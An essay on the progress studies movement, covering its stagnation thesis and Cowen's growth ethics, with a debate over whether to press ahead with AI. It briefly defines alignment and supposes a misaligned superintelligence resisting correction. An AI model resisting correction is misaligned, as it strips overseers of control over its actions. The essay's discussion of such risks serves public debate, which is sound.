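# The progress studies movement and its stance on AI risk

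## What progress studies is and where it came from

Progress studies is an intellectual movement of writers, researchers, company founders and funders who want to know why science, technology and living standards advance, and who want them to advance faster. The economist Tyler Cowen and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison named it in a July 2019 essay in *The Atlantic*. Its members think that growth in wealth and knowledge has been very good for people, that it slowed in rich countries about fifty years ago, and that better institutions could speed it up again.

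The entrepreneur and blogger Jason Crawford has done more than anyone to turn these convictions into a doctrine. According to Lovely (2022), in *Do we need a better understanding of 'progress'?*, Crawford starts from the fact that material life has improved enormously over about two centuries. He considers this improvement good because it gives people longer, healthier lives with more choice in them. He also holds that progress can stop, and that societies can speed it up or let it lapse. Most of the movement's programme depends on that last premise, since there would be little to do about progress if societies could not affect it.

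Crawford puts people first when improving human life means altering the natural world. Members of the movement generally care more about increasing total wealth than about how a society divides it, and their usual measure is GDP per head, the value of what a country produces divided by its population. Cowen defended that measure on moral grounds in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*.

### The essay of 2019

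Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote to Cowen unprompted around 2016 about one of Cowen's books, and the dinners that followed led to their essay *We Need a New Science of Progress* (Collison and Cowen, 2019). In it, they define progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complain that no broad movement studies this combination as a whole with the aim of getting more of it.

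The case for progress studies begins with compound growth, which turns small changes in the growth rate into large differences within a single generation. If discoveries and inventions raise living standards by 1 percent a year, children will be 35 percent better off than their parents by the time they grow up. At 3 percent a year, they will be about two and a half times better off.

Progress has tended to come from small places, such as Renaissance Florence, northern England in the early Industrial Revolution and Silicon Valley today. If some settings produce far more than others, perhaps people can learn what those settings have in common and build more of them. Scholars already know a good deal about this, but their knowledge is scattered across fields. Research on finding and training gifted students, for example, spans psychometrics, sociology, education and economics, and researchers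 in these fields often attend different conferences and publish in different journals.

Collison and Cowen also cite studies suggesting that large gains are still available. In one, Italian firms that received management training improved their productivity by 49 percent over fifteen years relative to similar firms that did not. In another, the economist Pierre Azoulay and co-authors concluded that long-term grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made promising scientists 96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work. Collison and Cowen treat the second finding with caution, but if it holds up, the usual way of funding science is far from the best.

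Unlike most scholarship, progress studies is meant to prescribe, and Collison and Cowen call it "closer to medicine than biology". Its students would ask what scientists and their funders ought to do differently, whereas an anthropologist observes scientists in order to understand them. Collison and Cowen had in mind something like a school of thought, which would not require new university departments. They noted that good climate research existed before anyone called it climate science, but that the name helped.

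### The stagnation thesis

The urgency comes from the stagnation thesis, the claim that technological and economic progress in rich countries has slowed since about 1970. Cowen brought it into public debate with his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, which prompted Collison's email. The book argued that the United States had eaten most of the "low-hanging fruit" that once made incomes grow easily.

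The economist Robert Gordon supplied the fullest history. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) reports that American output per hour of work grew by 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. If the 1920–1970 rate had continued, an hour's work in 2014 would have produced about two thirds more than it did.

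Rising education and growing stocks of equipment contributed about the same amount in all three periods, so Gordon traces the difference to growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra inputs do not explain. Economists treat it as the best available proxy for innovation, and it was almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two.

Gordon's explanation is that some inventions matter more than others. Electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived close together in the late nineteenth century and transformed nearly everything people did, whereas the inventions since 1970 mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon 2016) gives the example of the office, which computers and the web had remade by about 2005 and which then changed very little for a decade. Gordon expected output per hour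 to grow by only 1.20 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. The latest official figure, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is higher, but it covers only the year to the third quarter of 2026 and leaves out farms and government, so it is not directly comparable with Gordon's long-run averages.

Science itself shows some of the same signs. In *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, and used the answers to judge how the quality of the winning work had changed over the decades. In physics, recent decades fared poorly. Collison and Nielsen could not rate the 1990s, because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize. That gap is only suggestive, since prize committees often wait decades. A ranking by living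 scientists may also favour discoveries that have had time to become famous through textbooks.

Within a week of naming the field, Cowen qualified its main premise, that progress has slowed. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, surveyed the available measures and found that those per person or per researcher mostly show a slowdown, while totals mostly do not. World output, for example, rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion, as China, India and others adopted and adapted existing technology. The stagnation thesis is therefore a claim about the technological frontier in rich countries.

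The most influential evidence on research effort came from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They work with a simple identity from growth theory:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Anyone who knows the growth rate and the number of researchers can work out how much each researcher contributes. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* recounts the same method applied to the whole American economy, where research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed.

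The arithmetic is sound, but the interpretation is open to dispute, partly because it depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn, whose yield rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008 while research stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity because the percentage growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year.

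A second problem is that the identity leaves no room for anything between an idea and its effect on output. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the two separately, using 45 years of data on American firms' patents. Patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms' average growth fell after allowing for growth in their patents. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them for legal and strategic reasons, but the result also holds for the patents that later inventions build on most. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, similarly finds that the returns to research have risen sharply, but that the gains do not last because new products seem to make rivals' technology obsolete faster.

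None of this means that growth has returned to its 1950s rate. It shifts the suspected problem from research to the market, where good new technology may spread too slowly or strong new firms may fail to displace weak old ones. Either explanation suits the movement better than Gordon's view that the great inventions could happen only once and that nobody is to blame for the slowdown. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in the movement's best-known magazine, Works in Progress, gives the movement's answer in its title.

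### Who belongs to it

Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Collison brought money and Silicon Valley connections. Crawford began *The Roots of Progress* as a spare-time blog in early 2017. It became Crawford's full-time job and then an institute, as Crawford recalls in Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on the Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. In 2021, Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on American science and technology policy. The economist Matt Clancy started a newsletter that explains academic research on innovation. Collison lists the newsletter among the essay's early offshoots.

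Supporters of several older or neighbouring causes have gathered around these people. Libertarian advocates of growth were there from the beginning. Cowen comes from that tradition, and Crawford comes from a related one, Ayn Rand's objectivism. Adam Thierer, another libertarian, welcomed the new field in the Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019). He contrasted "permissionless innovation", which lets people try things first, with the precautionary principle, which restrains a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough.

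Supply-side progressives reach similar conclusions from the left. Their best-known voices, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, argue in *Abundance* that scarcity is a choice and that progressives must learn to build again. Mortazavi (2025) notes that they direct much of their criticism at the way Democrats govern. This camp is also broad, and *Varieties of Abundance* (Teles, 2025) describes a "Left Abundance" exemplified by Zohran Mamdani, then a nominee for mayor of New York, whose platform included faster housebuilding and publicly owned supermarkets. American dynamism is more distant from all of these groups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the label for its investments in companies that serve the national interest, especially in defence, aerospace and manufacturing.

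Other strands each focus on a single subject. Housing reformers, who call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), want cities to permit more building. Metascience is the study of how science works as an institution, including who gets grants and for how long. Ecomodernists hope to protect the environment through better technology and abundant clean energy instead of lower consumption. The movement's first conference, in 2024, covered all of these causes. Scott Alexander described it in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Attendees agreed that people should have a hundred times as much energy with no emissions, but argued about whether solar or nuclear power would provide it. Many speakers attacked regulation, but Alexander did not find the event libertarian. People wanted rules for safety and the environment, but thought the existing ones were stupid.

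Shared obstacles, such as slow permits and timid funders, unite the coalition more than any shared theory of politics does. Members who agree about zoning may well agree about little else, and the case for more housing doesn't imply a view on AI.

### The early objections

The 2019 essay irritated many academics, who objected that historians, sociologists and economists had been studying progress all along. The economist Diane Coyle described this reaction in Project Syndicate and quoted the Oxford researcher Gina Neff, who pointed out that the Industrial Revolution had given rise to sociology, or "Progress Studies 1.0". Coyle agreed but still thought Collison and Cowen had a point, because universities reward narrow specialists and so neglect large questions.

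*Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, published in the magazine Lady Science, was much harsher. It accused Collison and Cowen of taking credit for interdisciplinary research. It also argued that American business and the American state had pursued progress for decades, especially during the Cold War, and had excused a good deal of harm in its name, and it asked who all this progress was supposed to benefit.

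Cowen answered the charge of ignorance in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress*, saying that at least nine paragraphs of a short essay discuss antecedents. The stronger reply is that Collison and Cowen wanted more than a new academic subject. They had asked for communities, journals and conferences, and for universities, funders and governments to act on what researchers found. Alexander later compared the result to gender studies, a field at the center of a network of scholars and activists who want to change things. The objection about precedence fails by that standard, because historians of technology had not set out to rewrite grant rules.

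The question of who benefits is harder to dismiss. Lovely observed in 2022 that the movement paid much more attention to the technological frontier in rich democracies than to growth in poor countries. Crawford replied in *BBC Future covers progress studies* that material progress is underrated and that economic growth should count as a humanitarian concern. That explains the movement's interest in growth, but not why it focuses on rich places such as California.

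### The problem AI poses

Lovely also raised the objection that now divides the movement, which is that faster technological progress may not be better. One term used in this debate is "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one even if most people survived.

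Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of programming their goals directly, and a system that behaves well in training may have learned something other than what they meant to teach. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could resist correction and might succeed. People who discuss this risk often state a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because people do not always give a time limit or mean the same catastrophe.

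AI is an awkward subject for progress studies because the technology that poses the danger could also restore growth. Bloom and colleagues express growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Rich countries have made up for falling research productivity by adding researchers, but they cannot do so forever, especially if world population begins to shrink. AI systems that can do research would remove that limit, since a company can run more copies of a system far faster than a society can raise and educate scientists. If Fort and colleagues are right that the bottleneck lies in markets, AI would raise growth less, but it would still be the most likely way out of stagnation that anyone has proposed.

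The ability to do research better than people is also what makes a misaligned AI system dangerous. Some of the movement's own members think that AI, the technology most likely to end the stagnation, could destroy humanity. Alexander found the movement's 2024 conference less enthusiastic about acceleration than an outsider might expect. Most of the people Alexander spoke to were worried about safety and unsure where AI was heading, but still supported it "out of some generic loyalty to Progress".

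## The moral case for growth and its limits

How much danger to accept for faster progress depends partly on what the progress is worth. The most developed answer from within the movement is Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, published in October 2018 by Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Collison's company. Cowen argues that a society should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights, and be much less sure of its other political opinions.

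### From compound growth to a moral rule

*The Case for the Longer Term* (Cowen, 2019) summarises the argument, which begins with what economists call the aggregation problem. Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

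Cowen avoids this problem with a comparison that hardly anyone would dispute. Life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. If a much richer society is better, then so are the choices that lead to it by raising the growth rate and keeping it high. Any single tax or trade decision will still have losers, but over a few generations the difference in wealth becomes so large that it outweighs disagreements over whose preferences should count.

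Cowen uses "wealth" to mean more than GDP. *Stubborn Attachments*, as extracted on sive.rs, defines "Wealth Plus" as the total value produced over a period, including leisure, work done at home and a pleasant environment. A country that raised its GDP by polluting its rivers might therefore reduce its Wealth Plus.

The next step is compounding. If income grows at a rate *g* for *t* years, then

final income = starting income × (1 + *g*)^*t*

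Over 120 years, growth of 1 percent a year multiplies income by 3.3 and growth of 2 percent multiplies it by 10.8, so the faster economy ends up about 3.3 times as rich as the slower one. Cowen gives the example of the United States: if it had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

These gains arrive late, so their moral importance depends on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. At a rate *r*, a benefit or harm *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 5 percent, one death today counts as much as about 39 billion deaths 500 years from now. At 1 percent, it counts as much as about 145, and at 0.1 percent, fewer than two.

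Cowen thinks the discount rate for well-being should be close to zero. We don't think people matter less because they live far away, and he sees no reason to treat distance in time differently. A company can still discount its future income, since money that arrives early can earn interest. Cowen's argument requires only that the prospect of a far better future carry decisive weight in what people choose now, so the rate doesn't have to be exactly zero.

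Several critics doubt that this solves the aggregation problem. According to the Cato Institute's critical review, *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen assumes that everyone will agree on what Wealth Plus means, and Arrow's theorem shows that such agreement is impossible. I think this overstates the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every possible set of preferences but doesn't stop people from agreeing about easy cases. The theorem does matter when one path offers more leisure and cleaner air and another offers more goods, because someone then has to decide how much each is worth.

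Joshua Kim, a sociologist who took part in the debate in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, asks why people who are poor now should give anything up to make their richer grandchildren richer still. Even with growth below 2 percent, Kim expects American GDP per head to rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. Cowen replied that good spending on education also raises growth, so helping the poor conflicts less with growth than Kim supposes. Where the two do conflict, Cowen would redistribute only up to the point that maximises sustainable growth. Kim's objection still stands for anyone who thinks today's poor have a special claim.

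Cowen also addresses how anyone can aim at effects a century away. He accepts that stopping at a traffic light can change which children are born, and with them the rest of history. But he argues that a large enough goal is still worth pursuing despite this uncertainty, and that good institutions bring benefits in many possible futures. The philosopher Agnes Callard replied on Cato Unbound that if we know so little about the distant future, following his theory would mean doing roughly what we already do. Cowen disagreed, saying there is no reason to think the status quo already maximises sustainable growth.

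### What "sustainable" adds

Cowen's full rule is to maximise the growth of Wealth Plus, as long as civilisation survives and people's rights are respected. A civilisation whose economy grew at 4 percent a year for a century before it destroyed itself would fail this test. Existential risk is therefore built into the theory, even though Cowen spends most of the book on growth.

Cowen explained this emphasis in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018). Wiblin works at 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on doing good through one's career. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and explicit calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Cowen said that early drafts of the book had much more on existential risk. He cut this material over several years because other authors had begun to cover it, but said he had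 never repudiated any of it.

As a warning from history, Cowen's book cites a database of sixty civilisations, according to the extracts on sive.rs. They lasted 402.6 years on average, and those that arose after the fall of Rome lasted only 304.5. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a civilisation and when one ends. They measure political collapse, which people usually survive, so they provide very little evidence about extinction.

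Cowen defends putting growth first mainly by arguing that growth and stability usually go together. A poor country can't defend itself, and a stagnant one will struggle to pay for the science that might deflect an asteroid. Wiblin objected that this supports having enough growth but doesn't show that going from 4 to 8 percent would make anyone safer. Cowen answered that the United States was growing at only 2.7 percent in the middle of a strong recovery, so growing too fast was hardly the problem. That was a fair reply in 2018, but it wouldn't answer the objection if a technology made growth several times faster.

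The economist Eli Dourado asked on Cato Unbound what happens when growth and survival conflict. Imagine a gamble with a 50 percent chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50 percent chance of destroying civilisation. Expected wealth rises by half, yet Dourado supposed that Cowen would refuse. Dourado suggested two ways of justifying the refusal:

- Society could judge any gamble that might destroy civilisation by its worst outcome, and judge all other gambles by their average outcome.
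- Society could build caution into the measure of wealth itself, so that large losses count for more than equally large gains. It would then have to decide how cautious to be.

The first rule would allow a lot of ordinary risk. Dourado wants looser safety standards for new technologies, and doubts that we would have cars or planes if their inventors had faced today's standards. But the rule fails for a useful technology with even a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation, because it would forbid the technology whatever its benefits. The second rule avoids this problem, but only if someone can quantify the caution.

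Cowen said he puts special weight on the costs of extinction and would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49, even though the bet has a positive expected return. He also admitted that his book has no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, but said that better institutions would improve both in most cases that matter. His theory therefore gives survival great weight but doesn't specify how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk.

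### How long civilisation may last

Cowen is surprisingly pessimistic for such a strong advocate of growth. On Conversations with Tyler, he said that extinction within a hundred years was extremely unlikely, but he saw at least a 10 percent chance of civilisation collapsing into something poor and violent within a thousand. He considered war the main danger, and put the chance of two countries exchanging nuclear weapons within 30 years at about 5 percent. If that risk stayed constant, an exchange would be about 80 percent likely within a thousand years, though it might not bring civilisation down. He also worried about weapons becoming cheap enough for small groups, and expected the risk of extinction to rise over the coming century.

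In the same interview he used 10,000 years as an example of when everything might end. In 2020 he told the podcaster Patel, in *The Great Reset*, that he had guessed, half in jest, that people had another 700 or 800 years. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10 percent over a thousand years gives civilisation about 9,500 more years on average, whereas an average of 750 years requires a yearly risk about thirteen times as high. I don't put much weight on either number, but the argument depends heavily on which one is used.

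Cowen told Patel that the case for growth needs a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long. If civilisation will end soon, growth has no time to compound. If it could last for millions of years, then protecting it matters so much that "you end up not caring much about growth at all". Cowen wants to avoid this conclusion, which is close to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do now.

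### Speed or safety

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes a very long horizon and begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Suppose civilisation could flourish for *T* years, each as good as the others. Cutting the risk of extinction by a fraction *p* is then worth *pT* years of flourishing, and a delay of *d* years costs *d*. Safety is the better choice whenever

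*d* < *pT*

With a horizon of a billion years, one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. (EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use the phrase for what extinction would cost, although Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.)

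By the same formula, if civilisation has 10,000 years left, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 100 years. At Cowen's shorter horizon of 750 years, it justifies only seven and a half, so someone who accepted that horizon could reasonably reject a ten-year delay that cut the risk by that much. Rejecting it would be a mistake at 10,000 years, so even Cowen's longer horizon leaves a strong case for safety.

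The calculation is crude, partly because it assumes a fixed date for the end of civilisation. If life keeps getting better until then, a delay does more harm than the formula implies, because it removes the best years. But if civilisation ends because people invent better weapons, slower invention might postpone the end, and the delay would do less harm. Cowen's worry about cheap, portable weapons supports the second possibility, while his belief that growth also funds protection counts against it. Economists have since built formal models of which effect is larger.

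A bigger problem for Cowen is that nobody knows the horizon. If you think civilisation has a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, your expected horizon is at least 10 million years, and avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of 100,000 years. Wiblin made a similar point on Conversations with Tyler, saying that even a 10 percent chance of a vast future should carry great weight.

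Cowen agreed, but compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is enough reason to believe in God. Most people are wary of that argument, and Cowen thinks they are right to be. He also admitted that the objection could apply to his own book, if a long run of growth has only a 1 percent chance of happening.

I don't think the comparison helps Cowen much, because people buy insurance against risks well below 1 percent. To set the long future aside, he needs either a general rule for ignoring small probabilities, which he doesn't give, or good reasons to think the chance is much smaller. He does offer some reasons, including the difficulty of space travel and the lack of any sign of aliens who have managed it. These make a billion-year future less likely, but they would have to make it extremely unlikely to change the calculation.

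Cowen also told Patel that people who are optimistic about space can avoid obsessing over safety, because settling galaxies would bring enormous gains. Bostrom's argument goes against this, since he assumes that people can settle space and still puts safety first. Cowen would be right if settling other worlds were the best protection against extinction.

The case for speed is stronger on a person-affecting view. In the version Bostrom considers, we owe nothing to people who might never exist, so extinction is bad because of the harm to the people it kills. Bostrom estimated that it would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty and disease. If faster progress might also let living people survive much longer, they have a strong reason to want it soon. Cowen can't easily use this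 argument because, as he told Wiblin, he adds up everyone's welfare, including that of future people, within the limits that rights impose.

Crawford values progress for the longer, healthier lives and wider choices it brings, without adding up welfare in this way. These benefits would be good however many people come later.

Cowen's most practical reply is that we have no good way to make ourselves safer by slowing down. He asked Wiblin to imagine that the world would survive only if everyone lived like hobbits. Getting there, he said, would take brutal totalitarian rule, which might bring on the war it was meant to prevent. He thought it would be better to make dangerous technology safer, for instance with better warning systems for nuclear weapons. Cowen has since argued for going ahead with AI, but his argument here is about what people can do, so it gives him no reason to reject a safety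 measure that works. He said he would gladly fund good ideas for reducing the risk of nuclear war.

### Whether more wealth keeps making life better

Cowen's rule also depends on growth continuing to improve people's lives. Within any country, rich people report being much happier than poor people. Comparisons between countries are less clear, because people in some poor countries say they are quite content. Cowen thinks people in these countries use words like "content" differently. Kenyans report being more satisfied with their health than Americans do, but that probably doesn't mean Kenya has better hospitals. Surveys also leave out everyone who died because their country was too poor to save them.

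The point about the dead seems stronger to me than the point about language, which people could use to explain away almost any inconvenient survey. But the point about the dead is most persuasive for poor countries, where a little more money prevents many deaths. Cowen himself says that utilitarians, who judge actions by how much welfare they produce, have only modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable. He thinks the case is much stronger for someone who also values creativity, discovery and tolerance for their own sake. He adds that growth in rich countries helps poor ones, which export to them and adopt their technology.

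Wiblin suggested on Conversations with Tyler that future technology might make life a hundred or a thousand times better. Cowen doubted this and guessed that life could become about twice as good and quite a bit longer. His guess is in tension with the argument from compounding. Growth of 2 percent a year for 500 years would make people about 20,000 times richer. If their lives were only twice as good, nearly all of that wealth would not improve the average person's life.

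If there is a ceiling on how good life can get, faster growth mostly means reaching it sooner, while extinction means losing all the good lives that would have followed. This strengthens the case for safety. Growth could also support a larger population. Cowen expects the number of happy people to be what eventually matters, although he also expects the world's population to level off and then fall a little.

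### Rights when the outcome is uncertain

The last part of the theory is a commitment to absolute human rights, meant to stop anyone from doing terrible things in the name of growth. Cowen's example is that torturing and killing babies would be wrong even if it raised the growth rate. He calls this part of the book a placeholder and says little about which rights people have. Quillette's otherwise admiring review, *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), criticizes the lack of detail.

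An absolute rule against violating rights has to specify which risks count as violations. Building a power station or approving a new drug may well kill someone, though nobody can say who. If exposing people to any chance of death violates their rights, the rule forbids almost everything, including growth. Counting only deliberate killing would allow a company to risk everyone's life as long as it doesn't intend to hurt anybody. The sensible answer must lie somewhere in between, but finding it means weighing risks against benefits, and a right that depends on this weighing is no longer absolute.

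Cowen defends rights under uncertainty with the example of the Chinese government, which by some estimates was detaining up to a million people in camps in the northwest. An official might claim that the camps will make China more stable and help it grow. Cowen compared this speculative benefit to a lottery ticket, and said the uncertainty makes it easier to respect the detainees' rights. Wiblin pointed out that the consequences of respecting rights are uncertain too. Cowen then fell back on the view that some things are simply wrong. I find that convincing for the camps, where the victims are real and the benefit is a guess, but much less helpful for a dangerous new technology, where the harm is also a guess.

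Callard and Cowen debated the monetary value of a life on Cato Unbound. Cowen wrote that nobody should spend $1 million repairing a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild. He argued that replaceability should count for something with people too, and that less should therefore be spent on the elderly. Callard answered that one person can never replace another. Cowen replied that governments have to make trade-offs, so they need a way to compare lives.

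Callard thinks they can instead ask how much they owe each person. For example, she will read a student's essay outline but not a full draft, and she decides this without ranking the value of her students' minds. A government could decide in the same way how much protection from disaster it owes its citizens. But Callard proposed this approach for medical care and gave no figure even there, so a government would still have to decide how large a chance of killing everyone is too large.

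## Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead with AI

*Stubborn Attachments* left open how much danger to accept for the sake of growth. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen took up the question for AI in a Marginal Revolution essay called *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. The Free Press, an online newspaper, reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen argues that nobody can know how AI will turn out, and that Americans should go ahead with it anyway.

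### The argument of March 2023

Cowen starts by observing that recent decades have been calm. For as long as almost anyone alive can remember, the United States has dominated much of the world and kept its own people physically safe, and no truly radical technology has arrived (the stagnation thesis again). Cowen thinks people who have known only these conditions have been living "outside of history" and can't imagine what it is like to live through radical change.

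Cowen argues that AI is ending a period of calm. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, though he grants that there will be a lot of bad. He compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have helped cause the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Even so, he says, anyone replaying world history would choose to have the printing press without hesitation.

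Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do beyond the short term, just as nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw the effects of the printing press. When people predict catastrophe, he therefore declines to argue on their terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

He also suspects that long discussions of the future drift towards gloom whatever the evidence, because destroying things is easier than creating them. An explosion, for example, is much easier to describe than how a whole society will rearrange itself around a new technology. This is a fair reason to be wary of vivid stories, but it doesn't settle whether the danger from AI is real, because people can tell vivid stories about real dangers too.

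Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the wars and rivalries around Ukraine and Taiwan are already straining American dominance, and that the long period of relative calm will end whatever anyone decides about AI. He therefore asks whether we will "at least get something for our trouble". AI might bring cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If the United States waited, he argues, China would face the alignment problem first and solve it in its own way. He sees no hope of an international agreement, since governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

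Cowen's last argument is that refusing AI would be dangerous too. He asks what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and wonders whether such a society might perish with or without AI. He gives no evidence for this, and a country could be very cautious about one technology and still be confident about the rest.

Cowen still supports work on AI alignment, as he would support work on improving any other technology. He has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

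### Uncertainty without odds

Cowen's "radical uncertainty" is close to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. A life insurer faces risk. It can't tell which of its customers will die this year, but it can estimate from its records how many will. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody has records or a well-understood mechanism from which to work out the odds.

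Economists often illustrate the difference with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 balls, but nobody knows how many are red. Someone forced to name the probability of drawing red would probably say one half for both urns, yet most people would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know.

If AI is like the urn with unknown contents, then a p(doom) of 33 percent mostly reflects how someone feels. That is the best reason for Cowen to give no figure and to call extinction only a "distant possibility". But the same uncertainty rules out low estimates as firmly as high ones, and "distant" seems to imply a low one.

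Knightian uncertainty doesn't obviously favour going ahead either. One rule for choosing when the odds are unknown is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. If AI could kill everyone and waiting could not, this rule favours waiting. The economist Truman Bewley instead proposed keeping the status quo unless the alternative looks better under every probability that one can't rule out. Cowen can answer Bewley by denying that there is a status quo to keep. His claim that the calm is ending anyway therefore supports his conclusion more than his claim that nobody can predict the future.

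Cowen refuses to play double or nothing with the galaxy, so if he would go ahead with AI, he must think that the danger is well below the 49 percent risk in that bet, that the prize is far more than double, or that holding AI back is itself very dangerous. Each of these is a substantive belief about the future, and an agnostic would need a reason to hold it.

### "The safe uncertainty fallacy"

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't tell which version of Cowen's argument was strongest, so he considered three.

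On one reading, Cowen argues that AI probably won't kill everyone because no invention ever has. This argument relies on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The fact that no alien starship had ever killed humanity would reassure nobody. People can also choose whichever base rate suits them. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have caused no extinctions, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one, and says that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

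The fossil record is less clear-cut than that, since some of these species coexisted for a very long time. The record of inventions has a worse problem, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone. Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on either count. A base rate is useful only with an argument that the cases are alike, and Cowen offers none beyond comparing AI to fire and printing.

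Cowen may instead mean that there are so many possible futures that each one must be unlikely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead, and killing everyone would be one item on a list of a hundred. Alexander points out that anyone could make the danger look smaller by adding more items to the list. The items aren't equally likely or equally specific, so you can't work out their probabilities by counting them. This is a decisive objection to Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant. Many different chains of events could cause extinction, and their probabilities add up even if each one is small.

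The last reading is that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either.

Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent and asked Cowen to name a figure too. He added that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. That rule has the same problem as the list of alien scenarios. If someone knows only that a ball is a single colour, the rule gives 50 percent each to red, blue and green, which adds up to 150 percent. So Alexander shows that ignorance doesn't make a risk small, but his rule doesn't justify a high estimate either.

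He also quotes Cowen on the limits of prediction and then skips to the call to take the plunge, leaving out the best part of the essay, the paragraphs about the plane and the end of the calm. There Cowen compares two uncertain paths and prefers the one with more to gain. Cowen may be wrong about that comparison, but he isn't simply inferring safety from ignorance.

### Prediction without details

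Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, including the plane, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He agrees with Cowen about nearly every technology besides AI, wants more growth and less regulation, and was even happy with GPT-4. The most important of his five disagreements is that he expects most outcomes to be terrible once AI becomes much more capable than people.

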